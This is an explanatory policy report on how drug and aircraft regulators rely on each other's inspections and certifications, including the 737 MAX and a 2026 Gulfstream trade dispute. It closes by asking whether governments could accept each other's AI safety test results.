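Human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma are still outside the agreement, although the 2017 text required the joint committee to consider by July 2022 whether to include them. The two sides have found it easier to accept more inspections of ordinary drugs than to agree on these products.

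### Company secrets in inspection reports

A full inspection report can reveal how a company makes its drug. The EU had sent the FDA complete reports since 2003, but the FDA removed trade secrets from the reports it shared unless the company agreed to disclose them, according to FDAnews' *FDA, EMA Agree to Expanded Sharing of Inspection Information* (2017). In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to give certain trade secrets to foreign governments, and in August 2017 the FDA agreed to send full reports to the EMA and the European Commission's health department.

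The FDA's commissioner first had to certify that the two European bodies could keep the secrets. In a commitment that the FDA publishes, they make several promises:

- They will use the exceptions in the EU's transparency law to refuse public requests for the information.
- They will use trade secrets from factory inspections only for regulation, and not for criminal cases.
- They will tell the FDA if a court or parliament tries to obtain the information, as long as this doesn't harm the investigation.
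- They will tell the FDA if EU law changes in a way that affects these promises.

The commitment isn't legally binding. The main penalty for a leak would be losing future information, which is serious for regulators that use each other's reports every week.

EMA can't pass American trade secrets to a national authority that has no arrangement of its own with the FDA. The FDA therefore had to sign a separate arrangement with each EU country (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*). Under these arrangements, the FDA doesn't have to ask the company's permission each time it shares trade secrets.

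### Dividing one application among several regulators

Regulators can also divide the assessment of a single drug. In the Access Consortium, the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom share the review of each application that a company submits to at least two of them. The work is easy to divide because companies use a standard format with five modules. Module 3 covers manufacturing, module 4 covers laboratory and animal studies, and module 5 covers clinical trials, so three regulators could take one each. Module 1 contains national forms and labels, which each country reviews itself.

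The procedure of the Access Consortium (2021), updated in June 2025, sets out the timetable:

1. Each regulator assesses its share within 90 days, using its own national guidelines.
2. The others review its report within 25 days and can add questions.
3. The regulators send the company a joint list of questions, with any country-specific ones marked.
4. The company has 30 or 60 days to answer, and the regulators assess its answers and check each other's work again.
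5. Each country decides for itself.

The shared work takes at most 180 days of the regulators' time. In the last step, which the document calls "separate sovereign decisions", each regulator decides for itself, so a refusal in Canada has no effect on the decision in Australia. If the regulators can't agree about the data, any of them can ask for more information and do further review.

The division saves work because a 25-day check takes much less effort than a 90-day assessment. But a check protects less well against mistakes than a second full assessment, since the checker starts from someone else's report. The consortium doesn't use the scheme for provisional or conditional approvals, which rely on less complete evidence and would probably benefit most from a second full assessment.

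The June 2025 update also revised a pilot scheme for urgently needed drugs. One regulator leads the assessment of whether a drug should get a faster review, and the others check its work. If they disagree, the company can use the faster review in the countries whose regulators agreed to it.

Regulators share information about cancer drugs through Project Orbis, which the FDA started in May 2019, but they don't divide the assessment. The FDA's *Project Orbis* lists the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as partners. The agencies hold regular calls, and the FDA gives its partners its data analysis. They also share their questions for the company to avoid asking the same thing twice. Each agency conducts its own review and keeps its own timetable, according to the FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*, so the FDA can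 approve a drug while a partner is still waiting for answers.

In the first Orbis review, the United States, Australia and Canada approved the same treatment at the same time, but Canada approved it for a slightly different use. Unlike the arrangements for factory inspections, Orbis depends on the company's consent, because the company must sign a letter authorising the FDA to share information with each partner.

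### Lead assessors and disputes in the EU

EU countries go further than these schemes by making one joint decision on most innovative medicines. EMA's committee for human medicines picks two of its members, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur from different countries, to lead the assessment. The committee votes on an opinion, and the European Commission then issues an approval valid throughout the EU.

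Many other drugs, including many generics, go through national authorities. The company chooses one country, called the reference member state, to write the assessment report. The other countries where the company wants to sell the drug then have 90 days to approve the report and, with it, the drug. Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, lets them object only on the ground of a "potential serious risk to public health", which they have to explain in detail.

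If a country objects, the dispute goes through these stages:

1. A coordination group with a representative from each country has 60 days to find an agreement.
2. If it fails, the dispute goes to EMA's committee for human medicines. The committee has 60 days to give an opinion. The company can present its case.
3. If the company asks, the committee re-examines its opinion.
4. The Commission prepares a decision within 15 days of the final opinion and consults a committee of national governments.
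5. The Commission's decision binds every country involved, including the one that objected. They have 30 days to comply.

The first two stages alone can take about four months. Countries that have already accepted the report can approve the drug without waiting for the others to settle their disagreement.

The rule on grounds, which matters as much as the deadlines, doesn't let a country reject a drug because its doctors prefer another treatment or because its officials would have asked for a different trial. But the permitted ground of serious risk can include a drug that doesn't work, since patients might take it instead of one that does. EU countries accept the final ruling because they share the same drug law, run the committee together and can go to the EU's Court of Justice, while regulators outside the EU have no equivalent arrangements.

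A country can choose to rely on foreign approvals without a treaty. Since January 2024, Britain's drug regulator has had a shorter procedure for drugs already approved in Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States. The simplest applications take 60 days. Britain can still reject a drug, and the other regulators have not promised to accept British approvals in return. The Access Consortium (2022) says its work-sharing scheme for generic drugs follows the EU model of a lead country.

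### How often the FDA and EMA disagree

A second review looks like duplication if two regulators nearly always reach the same decision. In *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications* (2019), staff from the FDA and EMA compared their agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. They found that the agencies agreed on 91 to 98% of approvals. According to Paquet, the lower figure is for first decisions and the higher one is for decisions after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination.

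Only two disagreements lasted. EMA approved corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, but the FDA approved neither. Many of the temporary disagreements came from timing. According to *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019), most of the drugs that the FDA approved on the second attempt succeeded with data that EMA had already seen in its first review.

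The agencies most often disagreed because they drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked. The second most common cause was that they had received different clinical data. Brennan describes a later example of the first cause, glutamine for sickle cell disease. The FDA approved it because patients taking it in a trial had fewer hospital visits for pain crises than those on a placebo. In 2019 EMA's committee concluded that the main study hadn't shown this benefit.

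The agreement rates overstate how similarly the two agencies judge drugs. Most drugs that reach this stage are good enough to approve, so even careless reviewers would often agree. If each agency approved 90% of applications at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The study also covers only drugs that both agencies ruled on.

A better test of the agencies' agreement is a decision they refuse about as often as they grant, such as whether to give a promising drug extra help during development. *Considering Global Development* compared their answers on 176 products whose developers had applied to both agencies' schemes for this help. Both agencies said yes to 55 and no to 57, and they split on the other 64. They agreed on 63.6% of the products, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The paper examined 58 of the splits and found that the agencies had received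 different data in only seven.

EMA and the FDA can also approve the same drug for different patients. *EMA VS FDA APPROVALS OF INNOVATIVE MEDICINES*, a November 2026 conference study by Seguier, Moya and colleagues, examined 300 uses of drugs that both agencies had approved in some form since 2021. EMA's wording was narrower in 59% of cases, the FDA's in 24%, and the two were equivalent in 17%. The data came from a commercial database, and some of the differences may be small. For cancer drugs, *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted* attributes differences in the approved uses mainly to the agencies' policies. EMA didn't have more complete data for the drugs where the agencies differed than for those where they agreed.

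Many drugs are available in only one market because companies never applied in the other. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) followed 814 American approvals of treatments for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023. By the end of 2023 the EU had not authorised 271 of them, but EMA had refused only nine. After ruling out refusals, withdrawals and later approvals, the researchers concluded that companies had probably never applied for most of the rest, perhaps because they expected to earn too little in Europe. Recognising American approvals automatically might bring some of these drugs to European patients, but only if their makers wanted to sell them there.

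### Two Alzheimer's drugs

Aducanumab and lecanemab both remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The FDA and EMA disagreed about both drugs, for different reasons.

Biogen ran two large trials of aducanumab with the same design. A high dose seemed to slow patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers concluded that the successful trial wasn't good enough evidence that the drug worked. In June 2021 the FDA approved it anyway, through a route for serious diseases that accepts an indirect sign of benefit. The FDA judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. EMA's committee recommended refusal that December because the trials conflicted and nobody had shown that removing amyloid made patients better. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022, before a final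 decision.

The agencies reviewed the same trials but disagreed about what counts as proof. EMA could have avoided the argument by accepting the American approval, but it would then have adopted a decision that the FDA's own advisers opposed. Biogen later stopped selling the drug because sales had been poor and it wanted to spend the money on other treatments, including lecanemab, so the withdrawal doesn't prove EMA right.

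The evidence for lecanemab was stronger. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, the drug slowed decline over 18 months by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. It also caused swelling or bleeding in some patients' brains. The FDA gave it full approval in July 2023, with a prominent warning. A year later the EMA's committee recommended refusal because it thought such a small benefit didn't justify the risk.

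The maker asked for a re-examination, and in November 2024 the committee changed its mind about patients with early Alzheimer's who had no more than one copy of a gene variant called ApoE4. People with two copies had the highest risk of brain swelling and bleeding, and excluding them lowered the share of patients with swelling from 12.6% to 8.9%. The Commission approved lecanemab for the remaining group in April 2025.

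European patients therefore waited almost two years longer than American ones, and the EU approval still excludes those with two copies of the variant. Whether the delay and the exclusion were justified depends on how much risk a patient should take for a modest benefit. More data might narrow the disagreement, but regulators who agree on the data could still disagree about that.

### Thalidomide and the value of a second review

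Under full reliance, a regulator would approve whatever a trusted country has approved. The most famous example used to argue against this is thalidomide, which a West German company began selling as a sedative in 1957. The drug went on sale in more than 40 countries, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, often shortened or missing limbs.

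The American company Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. A new drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She doubted the evidence on how the body absorbed the drug. After reading a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked it to nerve damage, she asked Merrell for proof that it was safe in pregnancy, though she didn't know that it caused birth defects. Its West German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961, and Merrell gave up its application the following March. The FDA knows of 17 affected births in the United States, where Merrell had given doctors samples for what it called trials.

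Neither West Germany nor Britain required a government review of a drug's safety before it went on sale, so most of the foreign sales that Merrell could point to did not show that another regulator had examined thalidomide. The popular account, in which an American reviewer refused to follow foreign regulators, is therefore partly misleading.

Canada is a better test because its law did require companies to submit safety evidence before selling a drug. Canadian officials still let Merrell sell Kevadon from April 1961. If the United States had recognised Canadian approvals, Kevadon could have reached American pharmacies nearly eight months before the German withdrawal. Canada made this mistake despite having a real review and similar standards, so choosing trustworthy partners would not have been enough to keep the drug out.

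Independent review can also harm patients by delaying good drugs. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new drugs reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, a delay that critics called the "drug lag". Patients who die while waiting for a good drug are harder to count than children injured by a bad one, so a regulator has more to fear from a wrong approval than from a slow one. Thalidomide shows that a second review can prevent a disaster, but one case can't show how often it does, or whether it saves more people than the delays harm.

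Regulators can reduce the delay without giving up the second judgement. Under today's OECD rule, Kelsey would have had to accept Merrell's animal studies if a laboratory in a member country had run them to the agreed standards. She could still have decided that they didn't show the drug was safe.

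## Accepting another regulator's work: aircraft

Aircraft regulators accept more of each other's work than drug regulators do. If Airbus makes a minor change to an airliner and European regulators approve it, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the change without asking for an application. For a new type of aircraft, a foreign authority issues its own certificate but relies on most of the first authority's findings. This system let a fatal design fault in the Boeing 737 MAX reach airlines around the world, and foreign authorities then had to decide how far to trust the FAA on the repair.

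### How a second country approves an aircraft

The state of design is the country whose authority oversees the company that designed the aircraft. For Boeing, that is the United States. For Airbus, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the job on behalf of EU countries. Approval normally goes like this:

1. The manufacturer applies to its own authority, and they settle which safety rules the design has to meet.
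2. The manufacturer tests and analyses the design. The authority, or people to whom it has delegated the task, checks the results against each rule.
3. The authority issues a type certificate, which covers the design.
4. To sell the aircraft abroad, the manufacturer asks its own authority to send an application to the foreign one.
5. The foreign authority validates the certificate, which means that it issues its own on the basis of the first, after as much checking as the two countries' agreement allows.
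6. Once the aircraft is in service, the state of design leads on safety problems. It orders repairs or inspections through airworthiness directives, which other countries usually adopt.

The FAA and EASA have agreed rules for accepting each other's certifications, set out in EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. Each agency must treat the other's certification as if it had done the work itself under its own laws. The current edition, Revision 7, is dated 18 November 2023, and its latest amendment is dated 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page.

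### Sorting the changes

Manufacturers change their designs constantly, so most of the work between the two agencies concerns changes to aircraft that both have already approved. The procedures sort approvals into three routes:

| Route | What it covers | What the foreign authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, most repairs, and larger "basic" changes that need no new certificate | Nothing in advance, and it issues no approval of its own |
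| Streamlined validation | Basic changes that need a new or revised certificate, and most new piston engines and propellers | Issues its own certificate without a technical review |
| Technical validation | New types of aircraft, and major changes that meet any of ten criteria | Examines selected subjects before it decides |

The ten criteria include new technology, a novel use of existing technology, a new exemption from a safety rule, and any effect on a subject on the foreign authority's own list. The first authority decides whether a change meets them. If the first authority classifies a change as basic, the foreign authority must accept that classification and can review it only after issuing its own approval. Under streamlined validation, that approval is due within 15 working days for a design change and 20 for a new certificate, according to EASA's *FAQ n.44038* (2018).

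Every year, each agency audits a sample of the approvals it accepted without review. The results can lead to changes in the lists or the procedures, but not to reopening an approval unless the audit finds an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules.

Each side calls the subjects on its list "safety emphasis items". The list that EASA (2025) uses for large American aircraft runs to 20 pages and explains many of the entries. Some entries exist because the two agencies interpret the same rule differently. For example, an accident investigation revealed that the FAA accepts the position of the cockpit lever as showing pilots where devices such as the wing flaps are. EASA wants the cockpit to show the devices' actual position, in case they haven't moved with the lever. Other entries cover subjects where EASA's demands are stricter, such as pilots pushing the rudder back and forth,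 or where designs are changing quickly, such as cockpit touch screens.

The FAA keeps matching lists for European aircraft. Its *Non-Basic Classification Criteria And Safety Emphasis Items (SEI) List* cut the list for small aircraft from 61 items to nine. The document is dated 22 March 2019, nine days after the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

If the two agencies disagree about what a rule means, the agency that wrote the rule decides. Other disputes go up through the managers on both sides to a joint board. As with the EU and the FDA, the procedures name no outside body that could settle a dispute.

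### How the 737 MAX got its certificate

The FAA certified the first version of the MAX on 8 March 2017, almost five years after Boeing applied. Boeing had developed it from earlier 737s, which the FAA first certified in 1967, so unchanged parts of the design didn't have to meet the latest rules. EASA and other authorities then validated the American certificate. Revision 6 didn't introduce the three routes until 22 March 2018, so the edition in force was EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2015).

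The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX feel like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA (2021) later identified two faults in MCAS, which were that it relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and that it could reset itself and push the nose down repeatedly.

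The fullest account of the certification is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review submitted to the FAA on 11 October 2019. The review team came from NASA and ten aviation authorities: the FAA and those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The FAA's representatives on the team had not worked on certifying the MAX.

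American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own staff. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated organisation, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing programme. It first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It kept the safety documents on MCAS at first, then delegated those too. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did this work.

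The review team objected to how little the FAA knew about MCAS, not to delegation itself, which most countries use for some certification. The team believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying the software.

### What the authorities knew about MCAS

Boeing first designed the MAX's MCAS to act in tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it had to act more aggressively. The joint review found that Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans to describe this extension. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, and FAA specialists could not have learned from any of them which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design.

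Around early 2016 Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots. As a result, the FAA board that set the training requirements didn't know enough about the system to judge whether pilots needed training on it.

A foreign authority that relied on the FAA's findings was therefore relying on an agency that had not understood MCAS. It could have asked Boeing directly, but it had little reason to, because the documents hardly mentioned MCAS. Its airlines were no better informed, because pilots in every country used manuals that left MCAS out.

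Accounts differ on how much of this was deliberate. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the joint review had found Boeing withheld key information from regulators and pilots. The review itself more cautiously describes scattered and outdated documents and a deletion without a formal process, and doesn't establish a motive. The Democratic majority's staff on the House Transportation Committee went further. Their report, quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), said Boeing's management showed "a lack of transparency" and the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient".

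### Two crashes and three days in March

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved without their command. The directive did not require changes to MCAS, and the 737 MAX stayed in service.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. MCAS had activated on both flights. This time, other countries didn't wait for the state of design:

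| Date in March 2019 | Some of the authorities that stopped the aircraft flying, roughly in order |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU, India |
| 13 March | Canada, the United States |

On 11 March, while China was grounding its MAX aircraft, the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the plane airworthy. Canada and the United States grounded the plane after new satellite data showed that the two flights that crashed had followed similar paths.

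The joint review explains why foreign authorities had done so little between the crashes. The FAA took part in Indonesia's investigation of the Lion Air crash, and international rules forbid participants from sharing findings without the investigating country's consent. Authorities outside the investigation therefore depended on the FAA to act in their interest, and the FAA applied its own view of how much risk to accept. Some team members suggested that the FAA cut the risk it tolerates after a fatal crash to 10–25% of the normal level.

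The review also doubted that instructions to pilots are enough. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector later watched a crew hear the warning and leave their masks off.

### What else the joint review found

The review concluded that the FAA had followed its process for changed aircraft, but that the process was inadequate. The process dealt well with separate changes but badly with how they worked together. An aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because rule writers can't foresee every interaction in a complex system.

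Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that a pilot who felt strong forces on the controls would correct them immediately, as FAA guidance allowed. In both crashes the pilots apparently did not. Boeing's assumption also ignored differences in training between countries. American airlines generally need co-pilots with 1,500 hours of experience, while other countries require only a commercial licence. This doesn't prove that more experienced crews would have saved either aircraft, but it means that a certificate can contain assumptions about pilots that hold in the country that issued it and fail elsewhere. An authority that accepts the certificate accepts those assumptions too.

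### Conditions for flying again

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time it detected a problem, and pilots had to train in a simulator. EASA and Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, did their own reviews and added their own requirements, whereas in the past most countries would probably have followed the FAA at once.

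Early in the grounding, EASA set four conditions for lifting its ban. Investigators had to understand the crashes well enough, EASA had to approve the design changes itself and finish its own wider review, and pilots had to receive adequate training. EASA lifted the ban on 27 January 2021. European pilots got a procedure for silencing a false stall warning, which shakes the control column and can distract a crew in an emergency. EASA also restricted autopilot use in some high-precision landings, and Boeing agreed to make the aircraft better able to cope with failed sensors.

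Canada let the aircraft fly again on 20 January 2021, with its own procedure for silencing the false warning and its own training requirements. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

### Two opposite lessons

One lesson people draw from the MAX is that recognition spread a single error worldwide. Boeing's documents obscured the danger, and both the FAA and the authorities that validated its certificate missed it. In the earlier arithmetic, their misses were almost perfectly correlated, so each new certificate added little assurance to the first.

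Full certification by every country might not have solved this, because each authority would have received the same documents from Boeing. Validation now concentrates on subjects where the two authorities' rules differ, but the first authority could just as easily make a mistake where the rules are identical, and the second would have little reason to look there. One remedy would be for the second authority to pick some subjects at random and test them itself, including what happens when a sensor fails.

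But recognition also gave foreign authorities the standing and information to review what they had initially left to others. EASA and Canada had issued their own certificates, so they could reconsider those decisions and attach conditions to the aircraft's return. Under the FAA-EASA procedures, each agency keeps its right to information about a design, however little it reviewed at first. The authorities on the joint review also spent two weeks going through certification documents held by Boeing.

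This argument is stronger for the repair than for the grounding, where it is weak. China acted first, and any country can keep an aircraft out of its airspace without an agreement on certificates. The joint review depended on an invitation from the FAA, and its members complained that secrecy around the accident investigations had limited their work. The FAA also said the review would not inform its decision on returning the MAX to service. Foreign authorities therefore got their best look at MCAS only after 346 people had died. They could have asked about it earlier under the agreements, but nothing in the agreements alerted them to the need.

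### What changed after the MAX

The formal rules changed less than the practice did. Before the crashes, both sides wanted to do less checking. Aviation Today (2017) described Revision 6 as the latest effort to reduce unnecessary duplication. Revision 7, written after the crashes, keeps the three routes and still aims to reduce the foreign authority's involvement. Each agency must record its working hours on technical validations and its flight-test hours for new types, and a joint board reviews the figures every year.

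EASA and the FAA both added subjects relevant to a case like the MAX to their lists for closer checking. In September 2021 EASA added automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet handling rules, a category that closely fits MCAS. EASA gave no reason for the addition, so the link to the crashes is an inference. In December 2025 it added guidance on system safety requirements. The FAA added human factors, meaning how pilots interact with the aircraft, to its list for large European aircraft in April 2022.

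A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. This requirement may help foreign authorities more than any change to validation would, because they rely on what the FAA knows.

There is less public evidence on how closely authorities now examine each other's aircraft. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, writes that EASA is much more involved in new Boeing aircraft such as the 777X than it would be with Canadian or Brazilian designs, particularly on flight controls and human factors. Its blog is weak evidence, and the hours that the two agencies record would be better.

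paNOW's *Fact File* (2026), a fact check by The Canadian Press, quotes John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University. He said Canada had essentially rubber-stamped the MAX and now goes through American certificates "like a fine-tooth comb". He also blamed retirements and staff transfers for slower approvals, so greater care isn't the only reason for the longer waits.

### The dispute over Gulfstream in 2026

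Canada's slower approvals became a trade issue in January 2026. The FAA had certified four business jets made by the American company Gulfstream, the G500 (2018), G600 (2019), G700 (2024) and G800 (2025), but Canada hadn't approved any of them. Gulfstream competes with Bombardier, which is based in Montreal.

Gradek said the delay was about fuel freezing in cold weather. The FAA had granted Gulfstream an exemption from its rule on fuel icing, so that the company could certify the jets before dealing with the problem. Transport Canada hesitated to do the same. Under the FAA-EASA procedures, a new exemption is one of the reasons for a foreign authority to check more closely, so Canada's caution was consistent with how such agreements work. But EASA didn't think it had to wait, and approved the G800 in April 2025, the same month as the FAA.

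On 29 January, President Trump announced on social media that the United States was revoking the certificates of Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved the Gulfstreams (AIN, 2026). He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. Fortune (2026) counted 150 Global Express jets on the American register, which had more than 5,400 Canadian-made aircraft in all. ch-aviation pointed out that the president had no direct legal mandate to do this, since certification is the FAA's job. Officials soon indicated that any action would probably affect only new certificates, according to AVweb's *Trump Threatens Decertification, Tariffs on Canadian-Built Aircraft*.

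Canada didn't retaliate against American certificates. Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026) reported on 3 February that Canada was working with the FAA and both manufacturers. Transport Canada approved all four Gulfstream models that month. The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that American pressure had influenced the approvals, but Gradek believes the threat changed Canada's position. The FAA never revoked the Canadian certificates.

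Trump returned to the subject after trade talks collapsed in August. He claimed that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream jets for ten years, although the oldest of the four models had held its American certificate for less than eight years when Canada approved it. In September he threatened to block all Bombardier sales in the United States. His administration then banned imports of many Canadian alcoholic drinks, motorcycles and dairy products, but took no action against Bombardier. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026) reported that he dropped the threat in October. Bombardier employs 1,500 people in Wichita, Kansas, and Republican politicians from the state, including a senator in a difficult re-election campaign, had lobbied the White House.

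Recognition survived only in the sense that every certificate stayed valid. The agreement between the two countries may have helped, because it left certification with the FAA and gave the president no simple way to cancel it. But Trump said he backed down in October because of jobs in Kansas, so a Canadian company without American factories might have fared worse.

Canada's independence as a reviewer is harder to judge. If Transport Canada had settled its doubts about fuel icing by February, the timing was a coincidence and its review worked as it should. If it approved the jets because of the threat, a larger country used trade to overrule Canada's safety check, and other authorities should give the Canadian approvals less weight. A technical explanation from Transport Canada of how it handled the icing exemption would help show which happened.

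## Whether governments could accept each other's AI tests

Drug and aircraft regulators accept foreign work when they have good reasons to trust it. The argument for treating AI tests the same way has six premises. If all six hold, a second government learns almost nothing by repeating a test, so it should accept the first result and use its testers elsewhere.

| Premise | What medicines and aircraft regulators have |
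|---|---|
| Both governments mean the same model version | Inspection reports name the factory, and a type certificate fixes an aircraft's design |
| They agree on the method | Over 160 OECD test methods, and lists of where American and European aircraft rules differ |
| Each has checked the other's competence | The FDA's audits of every EU inspectorate |
| They are asking the same question | One definition of good manufacturing practice, with drug approval kept separate |
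| Neither favours its own companies | Conflict-of-interest checks on inspectors, but little protection against presidents |
| Someone watches the product after release | Further inspections, and repair orders from the country that certified the aircraft |

The 737 MAX showed that recognition can go ahead when a premise only seems to hold, so each one needs evidence.

### The same model, tested the same way

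Two institutes can confirm that they have the same open-weight model by comparing digital fingerprints of the files they downloaded. Whoever hosts the model can still change how it performs, for instance by compressing it.

With a closed model, testers usually send requests to the developer's servers and rely on the developer to tell them which version they are testing. They may also get a version that is never released to the public, such as an early o1 or GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

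The EU could check the model version for itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the AI Office demand access to a model's weights and the computers that host it. Institutes that depend on voluntary access have to negotiate for that.

Agreement on methods is further off. Chemists validate a test method by having several laboratories try it on the same substance and measuring how much the results vary. The Network's 2024 pilot was a small trial of this kind, and it revealed a 6.5-point error. The July 2025 hacking exercise mostly wasn't this kind of trial, because the three institutes tried different settings.

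The Network's guide is a start, but it covers only automatically graded tests. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, warn that evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different risk categories, benchmarks and attack tasks. The premise therefore nearly holds for a multiple-choice knowledge test but fails for an attack on a simulated network, where UK AISI wrote the test and no other institute appears to have published a result on its hardest range.

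### Competence and bias

No institute has published an audit of another. The Network's members have worked together without any formal assessment, although two of the ten have no documented model runs in the joint exercises.

An audit of training records and procedures would help, but it wouldn't show how often an institute misses a real danger. For a better check, a neutral team could train hidden skills into open models and count how many each institute finds. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one skill in ten, an institute would have to find 29 out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Finding ten out of ten would show, with the same confidence, only that its miss rate is below 26%. Planted skills may also be easier or harder to find than skills a model picks up in ordinary training, so even finding all of them would be limited evidence of how often an institute misses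 real dangers.

The premise about favouring national companies is the weakest of the six, because CAISI has promised to advocate for American interests in the Network and UK AISI depends on companies for access.

Bias matters less when a finding goes against the tester's interests. If CAISI reported that an American model could help someone make a biological weapon, foreign governments would have little reason to suspect favouritism, but a clean report on the same model would deserve more doubt. Governments could therefore agree to accept another country's adverse findings about its own companies long before they accept its clean reports.

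### Different questions, and nobody in charge afterwards

Governments assess the same model for different things. The AI Office assesses whether a provider complies with the AI Act and whether its model poses a systemic risk in the EU, including to fundamental rights. The American order of June 2026 set up a benchmark for hacking alone, and UK AISI concentrates on security. A British report on hacking could cover what the American benchmark measures and part of the systemic risk that the AI Office assesses, but it wouldn't establish whether a company had broken EU law.

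Medicines regulators have accepted each other's findings of fact and left the verdict to each country. AI institutes could do the same with narrow questions, such as how many steps of a given attack a model completes in ten attempts, though they would still have to agree on which facts matter.

After an AI model is released, no government has the role that the United States has for Boeing aircraft. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries from public information and found that only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. Open-weight models are even harder to manage after release, because no authority can withdraw them from use as it can an aircraft.

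### A ladder from methods to release decisions

Full mutual recognition isn't justified today, because none of the assumptions it depends on holds across the models and tests that matter most. But governments can accept something smaller than another government's whole release decision, and doing so depends on fewer assumptions.

| What one government accepts from another | Older example | AI testing in late 2026 |
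|---|---|---|
| Methods: how to design, run and report a test | OECD Test Guidelines | Common, through the Network's guide and shared software |
| Raw data: logs and transcripts, which it interprets itself | Laboratory studies under the OECD rule | Occasional, mostly with open-weight models |
| Test reports: findings of fact, without a repeat test | EU and US factory inspections | No standing agreement |
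| Conclusions: a judgement of how dangerous the product is | Aircraft authorities' findings that a design meets safety rules | No agreement |
| Release decisions | EU-wide drug approvals | No agreement |

Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Singapore-EU declaration to strengthen collaboration on AI safety* describes a 2024 arrangement that provides for joint evaluations of general-purpose models. Joint testing doesn't oblige either side to accept a result that the other produced alone.

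The Kimi K3 assessment may have reached the third step for a single model, if each institute ran only one of the two tests and endorsed the other's finding.

The ladder ranks the steps by how much trust they need, but secrecy can make a higher step easier than a lower one, because governments can often share the conclusion of a classified test more easily than its transcripts.

American release decisions already affect other countries without any agreement between governments. In June 2026, foreign users lost access to two Anthropic models under an American order that their governments hadn't recognised and had no formal way to question.

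### The Common Criteria and its cap

The closest existing case is the Common Criteria, an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A licensed laboratory examines the product and a national agency certifies it. Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. The standard has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which measure how thoroughly evaluators examined the product, so a product with a higher level isn't necessarily more secure.

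The members used to recognise certificates for any type of product up to EAL4. They replaced that arrangement in September 2014, and the current one has a lower general cap, as set out in BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity agency:

- Certificates for any product count up to EAL2. Recognition also covers checks on how the maker fixes flaws.
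- Certificates can rest on more thorough checks if the product follows a collaborative Protection Profile, a shared set of security requirements for one type of product. A testing laboratory, atsec (2014), noted that these checks can come from levels up to EAL4.

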